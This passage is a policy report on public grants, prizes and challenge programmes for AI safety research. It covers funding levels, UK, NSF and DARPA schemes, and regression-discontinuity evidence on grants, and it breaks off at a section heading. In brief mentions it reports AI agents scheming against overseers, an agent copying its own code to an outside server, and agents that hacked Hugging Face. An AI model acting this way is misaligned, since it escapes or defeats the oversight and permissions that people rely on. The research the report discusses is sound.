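# Public grants, prizes and challenge programmes as ways to fund AI safety research

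## AI safety research, who pays for it, and the case for public money

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the money for it comes from frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and a handful of philanthropic foundations, though governments have started to fund some of it. Governments have three established ways to fund research with uncertain outcomes: staged grants, which pay for a project one phase at a time; inducement prizes, which reward whoever reaches a stated goal; and challenge programmes, which are managed competitions with set tasks. Most of the causal evidence on such funding comes from small technology firms, where success is measured by patents, investment and revenue. A method that keeps an AI system under control may produce none of these, so it is unclear how much of the evidence applies to AI safety research.

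### What the research consists of

Alignment research tries to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The definition used by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also covers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping the system under human oversight. In one current project, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. These "black box" monitors use only what the agent writes and does, not its internal workings. Apollo's grant comes from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and foundations set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the grant with ten others.

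Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. A neural network is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) traces the most detailed branch of the field to the 2020 *Circuits* project. In that project, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how an image-recognition network builds complicated detectors, such as one for cars, from simpler ones for wheels and windows.

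Robustness research tests whether a system still behaves acceptably when its inputs are strange or somebody is trying to break it. The AI Safety Fund pays the research nonprofit FAR.AI to quantify what the project's title calls the "safety-adversary gap" in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. AI security research covers protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and using AI to defend other software. In this area, the fund supports Morgan State University in comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

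These fields overlap. One funder counts a monitor that detects scheming by a model as alignment work, while another counts it as security work. Much of the research in all of them consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Three ways to pay for it

The mechanisms differ in when the funder pays and who loses money if the research fails. With a staged grant, the funder pays before each phase of the work. A review between phases, called a stage gate, determines whether a project gets its next and usually larger payment. The best-known example is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the American programme of phased awards to small firms. The funder carries most of the risk, but the stage gate limits its loss on any one project.

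An inducement prize puts the risk on the entrants. The funder announces a goal and a reward, and pays only after somebody reaches the goal, so the other entrants bear their own costs. A challenge programme splits the risk between the funder and the entrants, because the organiser often gives finalists money to keep working before it pays the main prizes at the end. The organiser also sets the tasks and scores every team in the same way.

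Suppose four projects would each cost $1 million, and only one will work. Funding all four in full costs $4 million. Now suppose the funder first pays for a $200,000 initial phase of each project, and a review then stops two of the three that will fail. The funder spends $800,000 on the first phases and $1.6 million on completing the remaining two projects, or $2.4 million in all. The review saves nothing if every project passes, and if it stops the one that would have worked, all the money is wasted. The case for staging therefore depends on whether reviewers can tell early that a safety project is failing, which is much easier for software than for a theory of alignment.

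A prize does not lower the average cost of funding research, but it shifts the risk of failure to the research team. A team with a one-in-four chance of winning needs a $4 million prize to break even on average on a $1 million attempt, and a larger one to be compensated for the risk. Three times in four, the team loses its $1 million, which few university groups or small nonprofits can afford.

### Why the market may pay for too little

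The economic case for public money starts with spillovers. Rivals can benefit from a lab's safety research by reading the paper, hiring the people who wrote it or copying the method. Suppose a technique costs $50 million to develop and is worth $30 million to each of three labs. It is worth $90 million to the three labs combined, and it also benefits everyone else, but no single lab has a reason to pay for it. Trout notes that economists find such spillovers more often for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets.

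A lab also has to pay for a whole investigation before it learns whether the result has many uses, or any. Together with spillovers, this is the standard reason for public research grants. In AI safety, Trout separates marginal improvements to known techniques, which labs have made many of, from exploratory work such as the attempt to build systems with formally verifiable safety guarantees. The marginal improvements include refinements of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The market-failure argument is strong for exploratory work and fairly weak for marginal improvements.

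Competition adds a separate problem, because a lab that slows down to be careful may lose the market to one that does not. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three labs that each choose how much of their computing power, or compute, to spend on making their models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. A lab that speeds up therefore gets the full benefit of its better odds while bearing only part of the danger it adds. In the baseline scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts. It would take 69 months under a common rule that set the same share of compute for this research at every lab.

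Those figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race as fast as the scenario assumes. But the mechanism matches what people in the industry report. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes insiders who think the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October 2026 share-listing document of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

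As evidence of neglect, Trout points to reports of labs rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, its only group for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said safety research should have more or much more priority. None of this evidence measures how much funding is lacking. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and argues in the same article for compulsory insurance.

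For a public funder the racing model has an awkward implication. Gan tries a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the baseline share. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under the common rule on research shares it falls to 4.1%. Part of the gap comes from an assumption about how safety knowledge grows. If *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to the baseline is

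½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%),

so that half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute and the other half has sharply diminishing returns. Five times the compute then buys about 1.6 times the learning. Nobody knows whether real safety research behaves like this. Still, grants and prizes are a remedy for spillovers and early costs, and they leave the reward for speed where it was. An argument that rests on the race alone supports rules for the labs at least as well as it supports a research budget.

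### The case against

Labs already pay for the safety work they can use. For example, business customers will not give important tasks to a model that invents facts, so a lab that fixes this has a better product. Trout concedes that safety is hard to separate from quality, and that competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing frequent, visible failures. On this account, rare catastrophes are neglected because extra care to prevent them wins no customers. A programme that funds "AI safety" without distinguishing between these two kinds of failure will end up paying for product development.

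A second objection is that foundations with expert staff have looked for good safety projects for years and may already fund the best ones. A government that starts later would either pay for projects a foundation was about to fund or fund those that foundations had turned down.

The third is that some safety methods make models more capable. RLHF began as a way to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also did much to make chatbots worth paying for. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper on how a lab should divide its compute, that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that the two are hard to tell apart. In that paper's model, fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside as long as safety work does nothing for capability. When safety work does improve capability,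 the commitment is harder to get right.

This last objection bears directly on the main argument for public funding, because open publication would spread the capability gain to every lab along with the safety result. A funder can favour work with little commercial use, such as tests for dangerous behaviour or monitors for agents, but it cannot eliminate the problem.

### Additionality and crowding out

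All three objections depend on what would have happened without the public money. Additionality is the useful work that happens only because of public money. Crowding out occurs when public money displaces other money, or people, that would have gone to the same work.

Suppose a government gives ten AI safety projects $1 million each, and a foundation would otherwise have funded four of them. The government can report ten finished projects, but only six needed its money, so the taxpayer has paid $1.67 million for each additional project. The gain to the field depends on what the foundation does with its $4 million. If it funds four other safety projects that are just as good, the field still gains ten projects. If it buys malaria nets, the government has crowded out the foundation's safety funding, and $10 million of public spending has added $6 million to AI safety.

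Public funding can also draw people away from existing safety work. If seven of the ten projects hire their lead researcher from another safety group, and those groups cannot find replacements, the programme has paid for ten lead researchers but the field has gained only three. More money then mostly raises salaries. It therefore matters to programme design whether AI safety is now short of money or short of people.

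### The money in 2026

Frontier labs disclose little about what they spend on safety. One exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates its compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on superintelligence alignment over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

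The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, about three fifths of its total compute bill. A six per cent share for safety would be roughly $250 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would cost about $40 billion over a full year. If research still takes three fifths of that, the safety share comes to about $1.4 billion a year, excluding salaries. This calculation is rough because it extends one week's figure to a whole year and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Even so, one lab may spend more on its own safety work than philanthropists spend on the whole field.

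The labs' joint fund for outside researchers, the AI Safety Fund, is tiny by comparison. It has a little over $10 million in total, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs it, the latest 11 grantees were chosen from more than 100 proposals and share just over $5 million. The forum took over in 2025, when the institute that had run the fund announced it was closing, and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. Labs evidently spend far more on safety research they control than on research anyone can use, as one would expect from the spillover argument.

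Philanthropy has grown much faster. The largest published totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on course for more than $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years. Other foundations often fund work alongside Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

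Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving that works on the theory of alignment and on rigorous experiments, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Pirate Wires (2026) dates its founding to June 2026 and the news of the grant to the second week of July. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, published by Resolution, lists a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. The further money therefore depends on whether Resolution can spend it, whereas in a classic staged grant it would depend on what the first $108 million had produced. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. For comparison, the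 UK's Alignment Project, a government-led fund with private partners, has £27 million for its entire programme.

Coefficient Giving provides evidence both for and against a role for government funding. It expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its top priorities, and it names staff time as the main limit on doing more. A public programme could therefore fund decent projects that lack money without displacing other funders. But a well-informed funder would already have ranked those projects lower, so each may be less valuable. The foundation also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. It is trying to recruit founders through *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for new AI safety initiatives, and Resolution offers pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. Public grants that brought in new people from university mathematics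 or computer security would add more than grants that bid for existing AI safety researchers.

Another reason not to rely on philanthropy alone is that its funding could fall with AI valuations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of the frontier labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth. One example is Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If valuations fell, outside investigators could lose funding just when labs were under most pressure to economise on safety. Public budgets also rise and fall, but not necessarily at the same time as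 AI valuations.

### What researchers would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to rank the field's research areas for funders. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers that defined those sub-areas, to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

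Respondents scored each sub-area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the problem and putting the solution into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The number of ratings is in brackets.

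| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
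| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top entry is research on forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, but its rank depends on ratings from only three people. If one of them had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83, putting it third. Agent monitoring, with nine ratings, is the best-supported item in the table. Many respondents were also judging the field they work in, which may be why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The order within the table means very little. The broader preference for practical evaluation and monitoring over theory is more believable, although the two-year horizon already puts theory at a disadvantage.

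It is just as useful for a government to know which areas scored low on tractability. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some are security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain of AI hardware and software, or confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it. The rest involve understanding models deeply, including how to extract information a model has learned. For AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years.

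They did not ask who else was likely to pay. This omission matters most for the evaluations near the top of the table, because the labs run such tests themselves and the AI Safety Fund already supports several outside groups that design them. A high promise score means that $10 million would probably do some good there, but a public funder still has to find out whether that good would have happened anyway before it writes the call for proposals.

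## Government programmes that already fund AI safety research

Governments have issued several calls for AI safety research since 2023. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The UK AI Security Institute has run three grant schemes. In June 2026 the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a joint programme called AI Forge. All five work like grants, but DARPA has also run a challenge programme, the AI Cyber Challenge.

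### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, budgeted $20 million over two fiscal years for about nine projects a year. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, so the term covers self-driving cars and power grids as well as chatbots. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system. American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply.

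Part of the money came from a private $5 million grant to the NSF, recommended by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). If the $20 million included this grant, there were three public dollars for every private one. Some of the public money may not have been new to AI safety, because some of the same researchers could have applied to the NSF's general computer-science programmes. The NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid.

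The NSF also tried not to fund product development. It refused proposals whose safety benefit came mainly from better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. It also refused research on defending systems against attackers, which excluded much of AI security.

Applicants had to state what safety meant for their system, which assumptions about its surroundings the claim depended on, and how they would test it. A team working on a delivery robot, for example, might claim that it never hits a pedestrian as long as its cameras work and nobody nearby moves faster than a set speed. The team could use simulation to measure how often the claim fails. Reviewers can judge such a project fairly easily. The format suits a chatbot less well, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use one.

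The first 11 projects shared $10.9 million, averaging just under $1 million each, according to the NSF. Most belong to the older engineering tradition of making machines dependable. Princeton University proposed a supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when necessary. The University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then use them to improve the software. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, focused on power systems. Only two projects are plainly about generative AI. One is a Harvard study of theoretical safety guarantees, and the other, by UCLA and the University of Illinois, develops ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

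None of the 11 summaries mentions a model that schemes against its overseers, though the call for proposals listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures researchers should try to prevent. A funder worried about frontier models therefore got relatively little direct benefit for its money. It is not yet known whether the methods for robots will carry over to language models.

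It is early to judge the results, because a three-year project from the first round would end in 2026 and a four-year one in 2027, with the second round about a year behind. The NSF wrote its summaries of the first 11 projects when it announced the awards, so they contain plans but no findings. The agency said the whole programme would count as a success if developers of future systems could explain why their systems were safe to deploy and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Checking this would mean finding developers who use the methods and seeing whether their evidence has improved, which a list of papers would not show.

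### The first two British schemes

The UK government announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the AI summit in Seoul. They fund research on what happens when AI spreads through financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. A model can work as its developer intended and still cause trouble, for instance if many banks rely on it and all sell the same asset at once. The scheme was the first run by the UK AI Security Institute, and it selected 20 projects, according to the institute's *Grants*.

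The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. It is an ordinary grant scheme, despite its name, and applicants propose their own projects on subjects such as cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The institute takes two to four weeks to assess a first application. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks writing a full proposal with one of the institute's researchers, and get a decision within four weeks. The whole process takes eight to ten weeks, not much longer than the six weeks Coefficient Giving needed for its grant to Resolution.

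The institute asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which makes additionality a condition of the grant. This is a weak filter, because only the applicant knows what would happen without the grant, and every applicant has a reason to say the research would not go ahead. A better check would be to ask rejected applicants a year later whether they did the research anyway.

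The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones, though in exceptional cases the institute will consider one payment in advance. Paying in arrears limits the institute's losses, since it can stop paying when a project stalls, but the grantee has to cover its expenses first. A team spending a £200,000 grant evenly over a year would need almost £17,000 to get through the first month, and more if the payment came late. A university can manage that easily, but a nonprofit founded last month may not, and it is also the kind of applicant least likely to have another funder.

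### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's largest scheme opened on July 30, 2025, with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, and the UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, allowed for more in some cases. The institute's *Our priority research areas* let applicants choose between preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. A monitor that blocks an agent from copying its own code to an outside server would serve the first goal, and a method that trains the agent not to try would serve the second.

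The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most one applicant in 13 got a grant, but about three in five of those shortlisted did, so most rejections came before the shortlist.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set the application deadline for September 10 and the release of first-stage results for a week later, September 17. If the institute kept to its timetable, it assessed well over 100 applications a day for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks with a research sponsor to improve their plan, their budget and their account of how the work would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board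 assessed the full proposals. An economist or mathematician new to alignment gains a lot from the sponsor's help, but must first pass a stage that favours people who already know how to describe their work in the field's terms.

The institute wanted to attract newcomers, and its 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. It has described three of the projects in some detail.

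LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people. Another component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it.

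The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good results even when each participant pursues its own ends. They are also studying what changes when the designer of an AI system can make it forget, an option human institutions have never had.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, should reach solutions with known probabilities, and they want to find out whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

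These three grants probably differ a good deal in how much safety research they fund that would not have happened otherwise. LawZero had its own safety agenda and could take it to several philanthropic funders. The economics project seems more likely to have brought established researchers into alignment from another field. The Stanford project may advance capability as well as safety, since its team will test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance.

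### Where the £27 million went

Sixteen organisations, including the institute, now back the Alignment Project. The founding group included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026 and helped add £12 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new £27 million total.

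Canada and Australia take part in the same way. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, were among the first backers, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February. This is a cheap way for a smaller country to start, because Britain already has the reviewers and application system. The drawback is that a British institute runs the competition. Applicants from 42 countries competed for the money, and the winners came from eight.

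Official accounts differ on whether £27 million is the size of the fund or the total of the grants awarded. In February 2026, when the first grants were announced, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, which "will now be made available", and announced a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later reported that the first round had awarded "over £27 million" to more than 60 projects.

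Both versions are possible. Sixty grants out of £27 million would average £450,000, well within the permitted range. The later statement is more specific and fits what happened next. The summer round apparently did not take place, and the institute now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. If the first round used up the whole fund, a second would have needed new contributions. But the institute gives no reason for the change, and whoever rewrote the website may have reported the size of the fund as the total awarded. Adding up the individual grants would show which version is correct.

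The loss of the second round matters more than the wording. More than 700 applicants to the first round received no grant, and some presumably spent the spring rewriting their proposals for the second. A mathematician considering a move into alignment needs some confidence that there will be funding in three years, and a scheme that runs once does not provide it.

### AI Forge

The NSF's second attempt, AI Forge, has a military purpose. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, developed it with the NSF and what was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The three partners want AI that soldiers and intelligence officers can understand, control and protect from attack. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre has since become a body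 for testing and securing what the government now calls "SI systems".

The argument for public money here is a narrower form of the market-failure argument. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the research problems, describes work that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of the problems, such as stopping an agent that handles both secret and unclassified files from mixing them up. It is less convincing for problems such as keeping an agent within its permissions, which labs already have a reason to work on because any business that lets an agent into its accounts wants this. DARPA hopes that frontier AI companies will later invest in the same research, and eight of them helped to choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026.

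A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the forum through which universities apply. The procedure, as set out in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* (GovSignals is the company that supplies the software), has more steps than the British one:

1. A university joins the forum and receives the call for proposals.
2. It submits a five-page abstract on one of the listed research challenges.
3. The governing council picks some of the teams for a "Pitch Day", where they present their projects.
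4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, however many researchers it has in the field. This limits how many abstracts the council must read, but it means universities make the first selection, and a vice-president for research may choose on grounds that have little to do with AI safety. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Other foreign nationals can take part with approval. National laboratories cannot take part, which excludes some of the people with the most experience of securing computers against foreign governments.

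DARPA's official notice, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes several awards each year, ranging from $750,000 to "$3M or higher", for projects of up to one year. For the first cycle, GovSignals reports a lower cap of $1.5 million, which includes salaries and overheads but not cloud computing.

AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million for 12 months is four times the yearly amount of the largest grants the NSF offered in 2023 under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which came to $375,000 a year. A lab with staff engineers can use that much in a year, but a professor who relies on doctoral students will find it harder, since a doctorate takes about five years and the grant covers only one. The format suits work such as building and testing a monitor, but a theory of alignment would have to be nearly finished before the project began.

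Universities must agree to share what they produce, preferably under a permissive open-source licence. Any gain in capability will therefore reach foreign developers too, which is odd for a programme meant to serve national security.

### How the research challenges changed

The partners planned to revisit their list of challenges every six months because the technology moves so fast. The first list had 15 challenges in three areas. The second, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges in four areas.

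| Area | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the internal causes of behaviour; tracing failures after long sequences of actions; automated explanations; explaining what agents do; evaluating AI for scientific discovery | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Models that can be steered; records of where models, data and code came from; sandboxes for agents; intervening while an agent runs; tests that predict real performance | Keeping agents within authorised bounds; checking that they can still be steered when goals change; controlling AI that does research and experiments by itself |
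| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; attackers that adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Protecting a mission against attackers that adapt; keeping AI secure and available after a breach |
| Assurance | No separate area | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; maintaining the case for trusting a system over time |

Much of this is rearrangement, since both assurance challenges have clear forerunners in the first list, one under interpretability and the other under control. The more substantial change is that controlling AI that does research is now a challenge in its own right. In the first list, an AI scientist that went rogue was only an example of something a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that restricts what a program can reach) should contain. Tracking the origin of data and code, defending groups of agents and protecting systems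 that keep learning no longer have their own headings, though a team could probably fit its work on any of them under one of the broader ones.

Because the partners revise the list every six months, a university that fails in one cycle can try again in the next only if its idea matches the new list. A 12-month project will still be running when the partners replace the list it was written for, so its results may address a question they have since reworded. Six months is a sensible interval for choosing tests of current models but much too short for building up a research group.

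AI Forge has no results yet. GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first cycle has closed and gives October 23 as the date for publishing the next schedule. It lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes for the forum. DARPA describes the nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information as proof of urgent demand. The responses show that American universities are willing to fill in a form of up to eight pages for a possible $3 million, but they are little evidence of how many have people who can do the work.

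### Computing power and access to models

Computing may be the most useful support these programmes give many academics. Running experiments on a frontier model can cost more than a university grant normally allows, and few departments own enough hardware to train a large model. The Challenge Fund offers computing case by case. The Alignment Project can provide cloud computing and API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model over the internet. It also offers advice from the institute's alignment team throughout a project, and possible investment from private funders for work with commercial potential. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call promised an annual meeting of lead researchers.

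AI Forge promises the most. The NSF says it will combine academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". Applicants estimate the computing and model credits they need and leave the cost out of their main budget, so a team does not have to choose between hiring a researcher and running a larger experiment. Projects have no fixed ceiling. Reviewers will have to judge from a short abstract whether a request is reasonable, and applicants risk very little by asking for too much.

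Credits are enough for some kinds of research but not others. A team can test whether an agent will sabotage a task by giving it thousands of tasks through an API and recording what it does. To find out why the agent behaves that way, the team needs the model's weights, the numbers inside the model, which an ordinary API does not provide. Interpretability researchers outside the labs therefore mostly work on models whose developers publish the weights. A company can also alter or withdraw a model halfway through a project, after which nobody can repeat the early experiments. A funder that wants to support interpretability research would have to negotiate for more than credits, such as access to the weights inside the company's own secure systems.

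Credits also make budgets hard to compare. Credits with a list price of £1 million may cost the company that contributes them much less to provide, and they are worth nothing to a team whose research needs no computing. An announcement that adds them to cash at list price will overstate what the researchers received.

### Evidence of results

The official accounts of the five programmes describe budgets, applications and plans, but none includes an evaluation. This is expected for AI Forge, and the Alignment Project made its first awards too recently for most of the work to be finished. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the first programme that could reasonably have an evaluation, since its shorter projects have had about three years.

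The Alignment Project would be the easiest to study. Forty-one shortlisted proposals received no grant, although the scheme gave those applicants the same month of help as the winners. An evaluator could follow both groups and see who carried on with alignment research, who funded them, and what the research produced. If most of the 41 did the work with other funding, the grants added little. If most dropped the subject, that would suggest the grants mattered but not prove it, because the reviewers presumably picked the stronger proposals, and stronger teams are more likely to carry on with or without a grant.

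## What regression-discontinuity studies show about research grants

Reviewers give grants to the applicants they think are strongest, and strong applicants tend to do well with or without a grant. A funder that compares its winners with its losers will therefore usually overestimate the effect of its grants. Regression discontinuity reduces this error by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, where the size of the budget often determines who wins. Economists using this method have found large effects on young technology firms and much smaller effects on medical researchers.

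### From a ranking to an estimate

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) applied the method to the SBIR awards of the US Department of Energy (DOE), whose selection process suits it well. DOE officials announce a narrow topic, such as solar-powered desalination, and firms apply to work on it. Three outside experts review each application, and an official uses their reviews to rank the applicants. The official sends the ranking to a separate office, which decides how many awards the topic will get. DOE then funds that many firms, starting from the top of the ranking. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners.

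The official who ranks the firms does not know where the cutoff will fall. A firm in second place wins if the topic gets two awards and loses if it gets one, and the number of awards depends on things unrelated to the firm, such as the department's other commitments that year. Across hundreds of competitions, firms that just won should therefore closely resemble firms that just lost. If the winners then do much better, the award is the likely cause.

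In its simplest form, the estimating equation is

*Y* = *τW* + *f*(*R*) + *δ* + *ε*

*Y* is the outcome for one applicant, such as whether it later raised venture capital. *W* is 1 if the applicant won and 0 if it lost, so *τ* is the effect of winning. *R* is the applicant's rank relative to the cutoff, with the lowest-ranked winner at +1 and the highest-ranked loser at −1. The smooth function *f*(*R*), usually a straight line or a gentle curve, accounts for any gradual tendency of better-ranked applicants to do better. *δ* is a separate constant for each competition, called a fixed effect, which limits the comparison to firms that applied for the same topic at the same time. The error term, *ε*, covers everything else that affects the outcome.

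Take an invented programme that has run many competitions, with the following results:

| Rank relative to the cutoff | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that later raised investment | 6% | 9% | 12% | 25% | 28% | 31% |

On average, 28% of the winners and 9% of the losers raised investment, a gap of 19 points. But the share raising investment rises by three points with each rank on both sides of the cutoff, so part of the gap reflects differences the reviewers had already noticed. Extending the losers' line to the cutoff, at rank zero, gives 15%, and extending the winners' line gives 22%. The estimated effect of the grant is the difference of seven points, and the gap between the simple averages is nearly three times as large.

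The jump measures the effect of the grant only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If officials could move favoured firms above the cutoff, or applicants could find out how to clear it, the firms on either side would differ before the grants were made. Researchers therefore look for jumps in characteristics that the grant cannot have affected. In the online appendix to Howell's *Financing Innovation*, 9.1% of the firms just above the cutoff had already raised venture capital, against 8.4% of those just below, and their average ages were 9.4 and 10.4 years. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Howell also left out firms that had already won an award from the same DOE offices, because an earlier award might have improved their rank.

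Many studies also count the applicants on each side of the cutoff, since a cluster just above it suggests that someone moved them there. This check doesn't work with ranks, because every competition has exactly one applicant in each place. No check can rule out a difference that officials could see but that doesn't show up in the data.

### What a small award did for energy firms

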